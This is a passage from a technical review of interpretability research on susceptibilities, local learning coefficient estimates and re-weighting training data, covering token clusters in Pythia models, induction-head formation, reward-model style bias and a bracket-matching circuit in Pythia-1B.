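Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar coefficients, so they get similar responses in any network. Tokens with different coefficients get different responses if the network responds to the patterns on which they differ. Clusters therefore show which distinctions in the data affect the network. But a single mechanism can produce several clusters. In the two-weight example, the standardized responses are (−1, +1) for type 1 and (+1, −1) for type 2, so the two types would form separate clusters even though both weights work in the same way.

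Tokens may also end up in one cluster even if the network predicts some of them in one way and the rest in another, provided both ways involve the same components to the same degree. Since all 510 clusters come from one network, they can't show whether a second network with the same outputs would respond differently. Testing that would require comparing the two networks on the same tokens and knowing independently how each one works, as in the exhaustive study of automata.

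### Agreement with features and with larger models

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, and many of these features have a recognizable meaning. No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used three from Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

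A feature matches a cluster if, in at least 80% of the sampled contexts, its activity on the cluster's token is in the top tenth for the surrounding 60 tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) have a match. Almost all the matching features meet the same activity threshold in fewer than 5% of contexts from other clusters, so they aren't active everywhere.

This shows that activity and responses to data lead to some of the same categories. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the percentage, because several features are usually active on a token while each token belongs to at most one cluster. The control is also limited because it mostly compares a cluster with clusters of other tokens. A feature that detects every opening bracket could therefore match a cluster of brackets in function calls without distinguishing them from brackets in numbered lists. Comparing clusters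 of the same token in different roles would test whether this happens.

The clusters remain fairly coherent in larger models. Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the links between tokens using responses from five Pythia models with between 31 million and 1.4 billion weights. The original clusters had a conductance well below 1 in all five models, unlike random sets of tokens. When they searched these models for clusters from scratch, they found fewer, between 241 and 358, and most of the patterns had already appeared in the smallest model. They suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models, or that responses to many more patterns may blur the groups.

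All six models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so they share the same modes. Agreement between the models is evidence that they respond to the same patterns, but they could do so with different mechanisms. Comparing the clusters with random sets is also a weak test, because many clusters consist of a single token, and occurrences of one token might stay close together in any model.

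The comparison with Gaussian noise described earlier gives better evidence that the responses depend on the network's loss landscape. Replacing the posterior draws with noise produced fewer clusters, made the responses of different parts of the network more alike, and raised the first component's share from 71% to 87%.

### Networks trained on physical data

Nobody can list all the patterns a network ought to learn from language, but Hitchcock and colleagues worked with simulated physical systems, where the rules behind the data are known. One of their networks is the transformer introduced earlier, which learns grids with a path of filled sites from bottom to top. It has about 15 million weights and predicts the sites of a 16 by 16 grid one at a time, starting from the bottom row. Here h is again the probability of filling a site.

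Most sites don't affect whether a path exists, and these sites account for most of the loss, so the total loss reveals little about what the network has learned about paths. The researchers therefore also measured the loss separately at critical sites, which must be filled for a path to remain possible given the sites already seen. Their observable was the whole network's loss on grids for the chosen h.

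Over all sites, the response is negative for h below about 0.475 and positive above it, and it shrinks towards zero during training. Since 0.475 is the middle of the training range, Hitchcock and colleagues conclude that this response reflects how evenly the network fits the mixture of grids and has little to do with paths. At critical sites, the response is positive throughout and larger for smaller h. They infer that grids with small h make it easier to learn about paths, which is plausible because a sparse grid leaves fewer alternative routes.

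To test this, they trained new networks on data weighted towards small or large h. They gave each network the bottom half of a grid, let it fill in the top half and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks trained on more grids with small h learned to complete paths sooner, as predicted. Three simpler measurements were less useful for choosing the data. The loss didn't rise or fall steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was noisy. The alignment between this gradient and the gradient at critical sites ordered the values of h consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning about paths.

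This is a successful prediction about data, not mechanism, since the study doesn't compare networks that recognize paths in different ways. The distinction between the two responses also comes from the researchers' definition of a critical site, which they could give because they already knew the rule.

The second network predicts how 64 discs will move in a box under gravity. The data have no natural parameter, so the researchers re-weighted them by total collision force. They measured one response for all the attention heads together and one for the full network. Early in training, the heads' response is positive, so more collisions would raise their average loss. It then quickly becomes negative as the network's error on colliding discs falls sharply. The full network's response stays nearly flat.

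The choice of component therefore matters, as it did in the two-weight example, where the responses of the two halves cancelled in the total. The heads' response changes once the network can handle collisions, but so do the network's predictions, and the error on colliding discs already shows the change. Attention is also the only way for information to pass between discs in this architecture, so any solution had to involve the heads. With all the heads in one component, the measurement can't show which of them handle collisions, or whether another network might handle collisions differently.

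Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how much their results depend on the sampler's settings. They chose the settings by checking that the chains were stable, without using the susceptibilities, which makes it less likely that they tuned the sampler to produce the expected sign change. They set nβ to 50 for the grids and 1,385 for the discs, compared with 30 for the small language model and 3 for Pythia-14M, so the sizes of the responses are not comparable between these studies.

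## Retraining language models and reward models on re-weighted data

The second component of the response matrix groups the heads of the induction circuit, but this grouping is only a correlation. The heads might be associated with certain tokens because they help predict them, or because both depend on something else, such as how rare the tokens are. Retraining is a stronger test. If the component corresponds to the circuit, giving more or less weight to the tokens at one end of it should change how the circuit forms in a new network, and in a predictable direction.

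Such an experiment intervenes on the data, not on the circuit. It can show that certain tokens matter for the circuit's development, but someone might have found the same tokens without measuring responses.

### Weighting tokens by their second-component scores

Wang and Murfet ran this test on the two-layer transformer with sixteen heads. For a single component, their re-weighting formula changes each token's weight in proportion to its score. They scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps, then trained new networks on it for about 20,000 steps, going over it several times. Measuring the responses took roughly 500 times as much computation as training the original network.

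Tokens with a score below −2 had weight a in the loss, and tokens with a score above 0 kept a weight of 1. The weight changed linearly in between, so with a = 4, a token with a score of −1 had a weight of 2.5. With a = 0, tokens with a score below −2 stayed in the text as context, but the network learned nothing from predicting them. Wang and Murfet trained four networks for each of a = 0, 1, 2 and 4.

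They identified the circuit from attention alone, using one score for previous-token attention and another for prefix matching. The prefix-matching score measures how much a head, when run on repeated sequences, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

| Weight a | Induction heads | Susceptibilities for induction patterns | Variance explained by second component |
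|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | About a tenth of the baseline | 0.98% |
| 1 (baseline) | Usually one, sometimes two | Baseline | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier | Rise sooner, end slightly higher | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, often three | Rise sooner, end slightly higher | 2.16% |

The previous-token scores followed a similar pattern, so the re-weighting affected both layers of the circuit. The last column comes from one network per weight. The share of variance drops when the circuit is missing, but it is lower at a = 4 than in the baseline, so it doesn't track the number or strength of the induction heads.

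The networks trained at a = 0 also provide a test that observation couldn't. Judging by their attention scores, they lack induction heads, and their susceptibilities clearly differ from the baseline's. But this is an easy case, because their outputs differ from the baseline's too. The network at a = 0 had the highest loss on ordinary text, and its loss curve diverged from the baseline's at about the time the circuit normally forms. One could probably detect the missing circuit from the loss on repeated sequences.

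Like the bracket retraining, this experiment departs from the theory by making a large change to the data and starting the networks from random weights. Wang and Murfet also left the weights of tokens with positive scores, mostly word ends, at 1, although the formula would change them in the opposite direction. They therefore tested only the negative end of the component.

### Repetition as a simpler explanation

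The strongly negative tokens are mostly parts of repeated sequences. In Wang and Murfet's example, a biology abstract, the most negative scores belong to rare biochemical terms from their second appearance onwards. Induction heads lower the loss by predicting such repetitions, so leaving the repetitions out of the loss removes most of the pressure to form an induction head, and counting them four times increases it. Anyone who knew what induction heads do could have predicted these results without a theory of responses.

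Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran much the same experiment without susceptibilities. They trained models with a billion weights and ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the text, which was 31.7% of tokens. Only one of the 128 heads then reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in ordinary training.

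They also trained a model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, to check whether the effect depended on which tokens were ignored. After 5,000 steps, this model continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model trained with the rule. Wang and Murfet have no random control of this kind, and no control that masks repeated tokens by a rule.

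The rule was also fairly selective. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that a model must infer from a few examples and whose answers it can't copy, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy was 19.5% with the rule and 20.6% without it. When the examples never included the correct answer, the model trained with the rule scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the model trained without it. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to check for side effects and found that, at a = 0, the responses to word parts, word ends, numbers and opening delimiters also changed somewhat.

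A simple rule can therefore achieve most of what the re-weighting achieved, with far less computation. But the result counts slightly in favour of the susceptibilities, since the second component picked out the tokens that induction heads learn from without being given any such rule. Susceptibilities would be more useful for a mechanism whose training signal nobody could describe in advance.

### Comparisons that would show an added benefit

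One could divide the repeated tokens into those with strongly negative scores and those with scores near zero, matched for token frequency, position in the text and distance from the earlier occurrence. If ignoring the first group delayed induction heads more than ignoring the second, the susceptibilities would contain information beyond whether a token is repeated. Another version of this test would shuffle the scores among matched tokens.

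The comparison should also include simple statistics of the data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines frequency as the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability as the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. Setting a = 0 resembles lowering the reliability, because the network no longer gains from predicting many of the repeated continuations. A re-weighting based on susceptibilities should therefore do better than a simple rule that lowers the reliability by the same amount.

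Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, made this kind of comparison for influence functions, which are closely related to susceptibilities. For each training sample, they estimated how extra weight on it would change one head's contribution to copying in synthetic repeated sequences. The estimate uses gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian, both restricted to that head's parameters. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of those examined, suppressed or delayed induction heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect.

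They also duplicated samples that matched the influential ones in source, entropy (a measure of unpredictability), and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The influential samples still had the larger effect. So a measurement of how a component responds to data can detect more than repetition, although nobody has yet shown this for susceptibilities.

Removing or duplicating the samples mostly affected when induction heads developed, and the networks eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores. Induction heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the samples during part of the critical period. Samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others, and in the largest model, some heads lost their induction behaviour while others became stronger. The influence scores therefore seem to identify data that favour induction in general,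 regardless of which heads perform it.

### Re-weighting preferences for a reward model

The largest retraining experiment with susceptibilities concerns reward models. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. If f is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the model assigns the preference a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

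Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted responses. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion weights. They trained it on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes a short, a detailed and a formatted version of each correct and incorrect response. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the incorrect response has the richer style in the Hard ones.

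They used the whole model's average losses on these three sets as observables, which gave a response matrix with three rows (one per set) and one column per training pair. They aimed to change the Easy, Normal and Hard losses in the proportions +2, −1 and −2, and used the re-weighting formula to convert this target into a weight for each pair. The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56.

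About 5.3% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. This isn't equivalent to using a negative weight, because swapping multiplies the gradient by −exp(f) rather than −1, where f is the originally preferred response's score minus the other's. If f is 3, the swapped pair's gradient is about 20 times as large as the formula prescribes.

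The weights are also too large for the first-order theory, which predicts that the Hard loss will fall by about 2 at the chosen strength. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of only 0.69, and the loss can't be negative, so it could fall by 2 only if the original model was very confidently wrong. Wang, Donoway and Murfet accept that the theory gives the direction of the change but not its size.

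They also tried a fifteen-loss target that treats five subject areas separately. The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is another benchmark that did not contribute to the observables.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Re-weighted, three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
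| Re-weighted, fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three losses, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The improvement is real, but the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and the re-weighting strength, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

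### Weak and strong baselines

The closest published method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders to find formatting features and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Its best gains on the Hard comparisons were 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 when it chose features using samples from RM-Bench. Re-weighting appears to be about as effective, though the comparison is loose because SteerRM was tested on other reward models. Re-weighting also takes much more computation, since estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU hours and the model must then be retrained, while SteerRM requires no retraining.

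Wang, Donoway and Murfet also weighted pairs by the difference in length alone. In a single run, this raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. They conclude that weighting by susceptibilities does more than penalize length.

That baseline was much more aggressive than the re-weighting it was meant to imitate. By their formula, a pair whose length difference is one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of about −1.5, and the label swaps begin at about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers acknowledge that a gentler version might work better, but they don't test one. They also have no control that shuffles the same weights among the pairs.

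One of their follow-up experiments gives better evidence that the weights are informative. Re-weighting with three losses lowered the model's Easy accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous by 44.1 points. The weights led the researchers to suspect 2,112 training pairs, with an average weight of only 0.27, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. When they set these pairs' weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, which confirmed that the pairs' low weights had caused most of it. The overall gain on the Hard comparisons remained.

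### A smaller bias or a different mechanism

Suppose a reward model's score is its estimate of quality plus a bonus for style. The bonus helps on the Easy comparisons, cancels out on the Normal ones and hurts on the Hard ones. If the difference in estimated quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the original accuracies imply a bonus of about 0.67, and those after re-weighting with three losses imply about 0.23. The average difference in estimated quality barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.50. This rough calculation suggests that the model evaluates content about as well as before and gives style less weight. Reducing that weight would be enough to produce the overall result, without any new way of evaluating quality.

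The results by subject area are less consistent with a general reduction in the use of style.

| Subject area | Original data: Easy, Normal, Hard | Re-weighted, three losses: Easy, Normal, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5%, 73.2%, 29.9% | 65.5%, 74.3%, 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0%, 52.2%, 29.1% | 73.2%, 52.9%, 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7%, 60.6%, 21.4% | 77.3%, 58.4%, 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1%, 98.6%, 96.9% | 92.8%, 99.4%, 99.8% |
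| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3%, 92.2%, 74.9% | 52.2%, 75.4%, 89.1% |

The bias nearly disappears in chat, stays the same in code and reverses for both kinds of safety request, where the retrained model does best when the correct response has the plainer style. The retrained model therefore still depends on style, and part of the overall improvement comes from averaging biases in opposite directions. The fifteen-loss target avoids the large reversal, but it gains less on the Hard comparisons and loses more on RewardBench 2.

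The study doesn't test whether susceptibilities can distinguish a biased mechanism from a sound one that performs equally well on the original preferences. Wang, Donoway and Murfet don't report accuracies on the original preference pairs, but the two models probably differ in accuracy there, because style helps to predict the preferred response in those pairs and the new training data reverse some of the preferences. The bracket classifiers, by contrast, follow different rules but all fit the original training data.

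The researchers specified the bias through RM-Bench rather than discovering it with the susceptibilities, which they used to find training pairs that affect the benchmark losses. All the observables concern the whole model, so they don't show which components respond to style.

Without any new measurements, the same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The success within the Gemma family makes the method more practical, but it also suggests that the weights depend more on the preference data than on how one particular model computes its scores.

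One could test for a change of mechanism by applying SteerRM to the model before and after re-weighting. Suppressing the formatting features should have little effect on the retrained model's scores if it no longer uses formatting, but might still change them considerably if it has learned a penalty that offsets the old bonus. A test of the susceptibilities themselves would need two reward models with equal accuracy on the original pairs, one of which relies on a known style cue. It would check whether the models' susceptibilities to those pairs differ.

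## Comparison with a circuit found by intervention, and with plain curvature

The retraining experiments relied mostly on outward signs of a mechanism, such as attention scores or accuracy on a benchmark. Ji and colleagues instead used interventions to work out how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, completes nested brackets before measuring the loss around each of the model's components. They also checked whether LLC estimates contain information that ordinary curvature doesn't, which matters for every earlier result based on such estimates.

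### A five-stage circuit

The main experiments use strings of four kinds of bracket, correctly nested up to 16 deep. After ( [ ] {, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is }, because it matches the most recent bracket still open. A program can keep track of this with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to a list, deletes the last entry when it reads a closing bracket, and checks the last entry to see which closing bracket may come next.

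Ji and colleagues scored the model only where the next token was a closing bracket. Its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, which makes 144 components. To find the circuit, the researchers ablated components and then restored them one by one until the model recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct closing bracket. They assigned roles to components using attention patterns, path patching and probes, which are linear predictors fitted to a model's internal activity.

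| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | All eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the type of bracket required | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

They also found 24 directions in the model's activity that encode the contents of the stack. Removing these directions from the outputs of the stack-updating components lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses a stack-like representation, and the evidence doesn't depend on LLCs or curvature.

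### From weights to predictions

Interventions and geometry both depend on what Ji and colleagues call the response map, the function from a change u in a component's weights to the model's predictions on a fixed set of inputs. Running a head with altered weights and inserting its output into the original model gives exactly the same predictions as altering those weights in the model itself. An ablation is one large change to the weights, while an LLC estimate averages over many random changes.

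To measure a change, they use K(u), the average KL divergence from the original predictions to the altered ones. K is zero at u = 0 and can't be negative, so the trained weights are always an exact minimum of K. This avoids the negative estimates that Wang and colleagues got midway through training. The drawback is that K measures how tightly the weights preserve the model's current predictions, including its mistakes.

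For small u, K(u) is approximately ½·uᵀFu, where F is the component's Fisher information matrix. F is the curvature of the KL divergence at the trained weights, averaged over the inputs. Its eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, … are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The study calls half their sum the Fisher trace, A. If u is random noise with standard deviation r in every weight, the average of K is approximately r²A.

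The LLC is ρ/2 when the derivative of the response map has the same rank ρ everywhere near u = 0. The rank is the number of independent ways in which the predictions respond. When it is constant, one can choose coordinates so that the predictions depend on only ρ of them. K then lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squares of those ρ coordinates, and each square contributes 1/2 to the LLC.

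The result fails without constant rank. For K = (y + x²)² with both weights free, the rank is 1 throughout the neighbourhood and the LLC is 1/2. If we freeze y at zero, the loss becomes x⁴ and the LLC is 1/4, even though the derivative has rank 0 at x = 0. The automaton whose Hessian vanishes fails the constant-rank condition in the same way. So curvature can't replace the LLC in general, and whether it can in a trained language model has to be tested experimentally.

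### A soft count of constrained directions

For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate is the sum over directions given earlier. Ji and colleagues write τ for the inverse temperature, in place of nβ, and use a Gaussian prior with standard deviation r, so that 1/r² takes the place of γ. Along a direction with curvature μ, the posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1/(τμ + 1/r²), and τ times the average of μu²/2 is

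½ · τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ).

Steep directions therefore add about 1/2 each and shallow ones almost nothing, with the dividing line at a curvature of about 1/(τr²).

Suppose a component has one steep direction with μ = 1 and one shallow direction with μ = 0.001. The last column shows the total if the steep direction becomes four times as steep.

| τr² | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total | Total with μ = 4 for the steep one |
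|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.000005 | 0.0050 | 0.0192 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The exact LLC is 1 in every case. At the smaller value of τr², the estimate is almost exactly τr² times the Fisher trace, so the steep direction dominates the estimate, which nearly quadruples along with the trace. At the larger value, the estimate counts both directions regardless of how steep they are.

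Ji and colleagues estimated the spread of curvatures for every component at each of the 154 released training checkpoints and found no gap separating clearly constrained directions from clearly free ones. If there were such a gap, the count would level off as τr² increased. Instead, it grows roughly as the 0.6th power of τr² between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶. Head 7:4, one of the heads that read the required bracket type, has a Fisher trace of 0.050 at the end of training. With the study's median ratios, this implies a count of about 140 at 10⁴ and about 2,150 at 10⁶. Neither number is the head's LLC, because the count depends on how shallow a direction one chooses to include.

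### Agreement at the end of training

At the final checkpoint, the researchers compared each component's LLC estimate with its causal effect, measured as the KL divergence from setting its output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64 over all components, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. But at the setting they used, τr² = 10, the LLC estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997), so plain curvature would have agreed with the ablations about as well.

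On brackets in natural text, the agreement fell to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. This comparison has only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 for the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. But the circuit seems to matter there, since removing the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

The units also affect how strong the agreement looks. In these comparisons, r is relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. With the same absolute disturbance for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text, which made the agreement on natural text look moderate rather than weak. The overall size of the disturbance also changed, so the units may not explain the whole difference. But the mathematical examples showed that rescaling weights can change estimates without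 changing the function.

### Changes during training

A stronger test is whether geometry and causal effect change at the same times. For each component, Ji and colleagues computed the change in both between neighbouring checkpoints. They then computed partial rank correlations between these changes, controlling for changes in the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. They repeated this with each component's causal effect replaced by the median over all 144 components.

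| Geometric quantity | Correlation with own causal effect | Correlation with typical causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Count at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The entries are medians over the components. For the Fisher trace, the correlation is positive for 97% of components, and an independent set of strings gave similar results. Yet a component's trace follows the typical causal effect almost as closely as it follows the component's own effect. Most of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares, such as all components becoming more sensitive late in training.

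The shared trend plausibly arises because a component's Fisher trace depends on its input from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output, as well as on its own weights. The researchers combined weights from different checkpoints to estimate how much each source contributed to changes in the trace. The component's own weights accounted for only 21%, though the shares are approximate because such combinations are mismatched networks. Late in training, changes in the component's own weights would on average have lowered the trace, but changes in its input raised it. A rise in a component's trace is therefore weak evidence that the component itself has learned something.

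The gain Fisher is much more specific. It is the curvature of K with respect to g, at g = 0, when the component's whole output is multiplied by 1 + g. Setting g = −1 removes the output, so the gain Fisher measures the effect of a small step towards ablation. Its close agreement with ablation shows that the effect of a tiny reduction in output predicts the effect of complete removal. This is useful and requires no sampling, but the gain Fisher is closer to a small ablation than to an independent measurement. Once the gain Fisher is added to the controls, the Fisher trace has almost no remaining association with the causal effect.

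The count of constrained directions is also fairly specific to each component, but its median correlation with causal change is only 0.09 for the 26 components in the known circuit, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it grows in strength along directions that are already constrained. Similarly, in the table for two directions, making the steep direction four times as steep leaves the count at 0.995. An exact LLC would not detect this growth either.

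These correlations concern how much a component matters and when, but they don't test whether components that update the stack have a different geometry from those that read it. A smaller experiment comes closer. The researchers drew altered weights for head 14:1, which reads the bracket type, and examined how the resulting changes in its output affected the predictions. On synthetic strings, keeping only the part of each change along three directions associated with the closing brackets reproduced 67% of the effect, measured by KL divergence. Random sets of 94 directions reproduced less than 4%. The head's loss geometry on this task therefore depends largely on the variable it writes. However, the experiment used only eight draws, and on natural text the same three directions reproduced just 5% of the effect.

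### Beyond the parabola

Singular learning theory is most distinctive where the loss isn't quadratic, so Ji and colleagues measured the next term. Averaging over disturbances of either sign cancels the cubic term, which leaves

average of K ≈ r²A + r⁴B,

where B is the quartic coefficient. For K = u²/2 + cu⁴, the Fisher information is the same for every c, while B is 3c. A positive B means that the loss rises faster than a parabola, and a negative B means that it rises more slowly. To first order, the quartic term adds τr⁴B to the LLC estimate.

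The measurement stayed inside a region where the predictions hardly change. The KL divergence had to stay below 0.02, accuracy could move by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix could move by more than half its typical size. At τr² = 10⁴, the quartic term made up about 0.03% of the estimate, which for head 7:4 would be about 0.04 compared with a count of 140. B was also slightly negatively related to a component's causal effect, so it isn't a proxy for importance.

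At the scales the study could examine, the LLC estimate in Pythia-1B summarizes ordinary curvature. Higher-order effects could still matter closer to the limit in the LLC's definition. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds its full 1/4 to the estimate only when τ is very large. The study checked the quartic term directly only up to τr² = 10⁴.

### When two components interact

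Disturbing two components together adds mixed terms, which depend on both changes at once. Ji and colleagues construct an example with eight possible outputs, each labelled by three signs x, y and z that can be 1 or −1. One component adds ax to an output's score, the other adds by, and together they add κabz. If a = b = 0 is the reference point, then

K = log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab).

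For every κ, the model has the same predictions at the reference point, the same Fisher matrix and an LLC of 1. But when a and b are both −1, the last term is 0 for κ = 0 and about 1.3 for κ = 2, so the components act separately in the first case and jointly in the second. As in the mathematical examples, the curvature and the LLC miss this difference, and here a higher-order term reveals it.

In Pythia-1B, the researchers measured the part of each joint response that neither component could produce alone. They compared it over training with the extra effect of ablating both components together, controlling for the Fisher matrix. The median partial correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The association is weak but repeatable, and it depends heavily on the 28 circuit pairs that consist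 of two heads from layer 0.

Those eight heads back each other up for much of training. At step 32,000, ablating all of them together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the drops from ablating each one separately added up to 0.08. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03). Like ablation, curvature measured one head at a time can miss what the heads do jointly, as in the earlier example of an exact backup.

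Varying all eight heads at once did not help much. Their joint LLC estimate was 2% below the sum of the separate estimates at step 32,000 and 6% below it at the end of training. By then, the effects of the separate ablations added up to 1.33 and the joint ablation's effect was 1.56, so the gap had widened while the heads became far less redundant. The temperature is a likely reason, because at τr² = 10 the estimate is close to a Fisher trace, and the traces of separate components add up.

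### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues avoided SGLD in their main measurements because of its results on Pythia-1B. They tested it on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, running two chains for each of the 24 cases. The standard settings came from *DevInterp*, a software library by Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) that provides code for LLCs and susceptibilities but is not a study of their accuracy.

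Noise explains most of the chains' movement. After 160 steps that each add noise with variance 0.00001, the accumulated standard deviation is √0.0016, or 0.04, about three times the typical size of a weight in these cases. With steps ten times as large, the chains moved about seven times the typical size. No chain ended inside the region where predictions hardly change.

Most of the resulting LLC estimates were negative, although a true LLC cannot be negative. The gradient term had trained the model on the small set of bracket strings, so its loss fell below the initial value even as the noise moved the weights far from where they started.

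A stronger pull towards the trained weights doesn't solve the problem. To keep the weights within about a twentieth of their typical size, γ has to be about 700,000. The loss gradient then has almost no influence, and the chain in effect samples from the Gaussian prior alone. The average loss over these samples is r²A plus a tiny correction, so the method becomes a compute-intensive way to estimate the Fisher trace.

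Raising τ as well would restore the influence of the loss but make sampling harder. Steep directions require small steps, so the chain takes very long to explore shallow ones. Ji and colleagues tried this with a more careful sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step, and many runs failed the convergence checks at τ = 100,000 and above.

An LLC estimate made far from the trained weights can also mislead, because a rising curve may reflect little more than a falling loss. In an SGLD run on the full model with different settings, the average sampled loss at the final checkpoint was 10.6, close to the 10.8 of a model that guesses evenly among all 50,304 tokens. If the noise degrades the model this much at every checkpoint, the sampled loss stays about the same, and subtracting each checkpoint's own loss produces the loss curve upside down. Across all checkpoints, the full-model estimate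 correlated at about 0.99 with the negative of the loss.

These results may not apply to the smaller models. Wang and colleagues' settings allow a standard deviation of about 0.07 per weight, which would be roughly five times the typical weight in Pythia-1B. Narrower networks usually have larger weights, so the relative disturbance in a two-layer transformer could be much smaller. Anyone with the trained network could check this in minutes by comparing the draws with the trained weights and measuring how much the predictions change.

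### Evidence that the estimates carry a signal

The strongest reason not to dismiss the earlier estimates is that the LLC curves of attention heads matched independently assigned head types, and mostly did so again in new training runs. Even the distant SGLD draws in Pythia-1B carried some information about components. Their estimates followed the development of a probe for the distance back to the last unclosed bracket (partial correlation 0.46), which none of the local measurements did. But the correlation nearly vanished for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates matched the broad course of development but not its timing.

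Evidence from larger models comes from compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. If a model has a lower LLC, one should be able to round its weights more coarsely without harm. Their argument implies that the number of bits needed per weight is approximately

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise below 0.5. It increased almost linearly with the LLC estimate, with an R² of 0.98 over the checkpoints included in the fits.

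Rounding weights involves no sampling, so it is a useful check. It is limited evidence about mechanisms, because it concerns whole models and because both quantities rose during training. A shared trend could produce much of the fit, as it did for the Fisher trace. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is also a substantial change in the predictions, so the result suggests that the estimates measure how well a model withstands sizeable disturbances, which need not be the exponent in the LLC's definition. Urdshals and colleagues list the estimates' sensitivity to the settings and their likely gap from the true values as the main limitations. The tests of displacement in Pythia-1B used plain SGLD, but Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler, so nobody has shown that their draws strayed as far.

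The tests on deep linear networks are more direct. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers can recover the exact LLCs of such networks with up to about 100 million weights. No theorem explains why, because the existing convergence proofs assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly away from the solution, and deep linear networks violate this assumption.

In their tests, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical solutions. This complicates comparisons of mechanisms, because the sampler's bias can differ between the two solutions. Plain SGLD's bias would exaggerate a real difference in LLC between a typical solution and a highly degenerate one, but nobody knows whether transformers show the same pattern.

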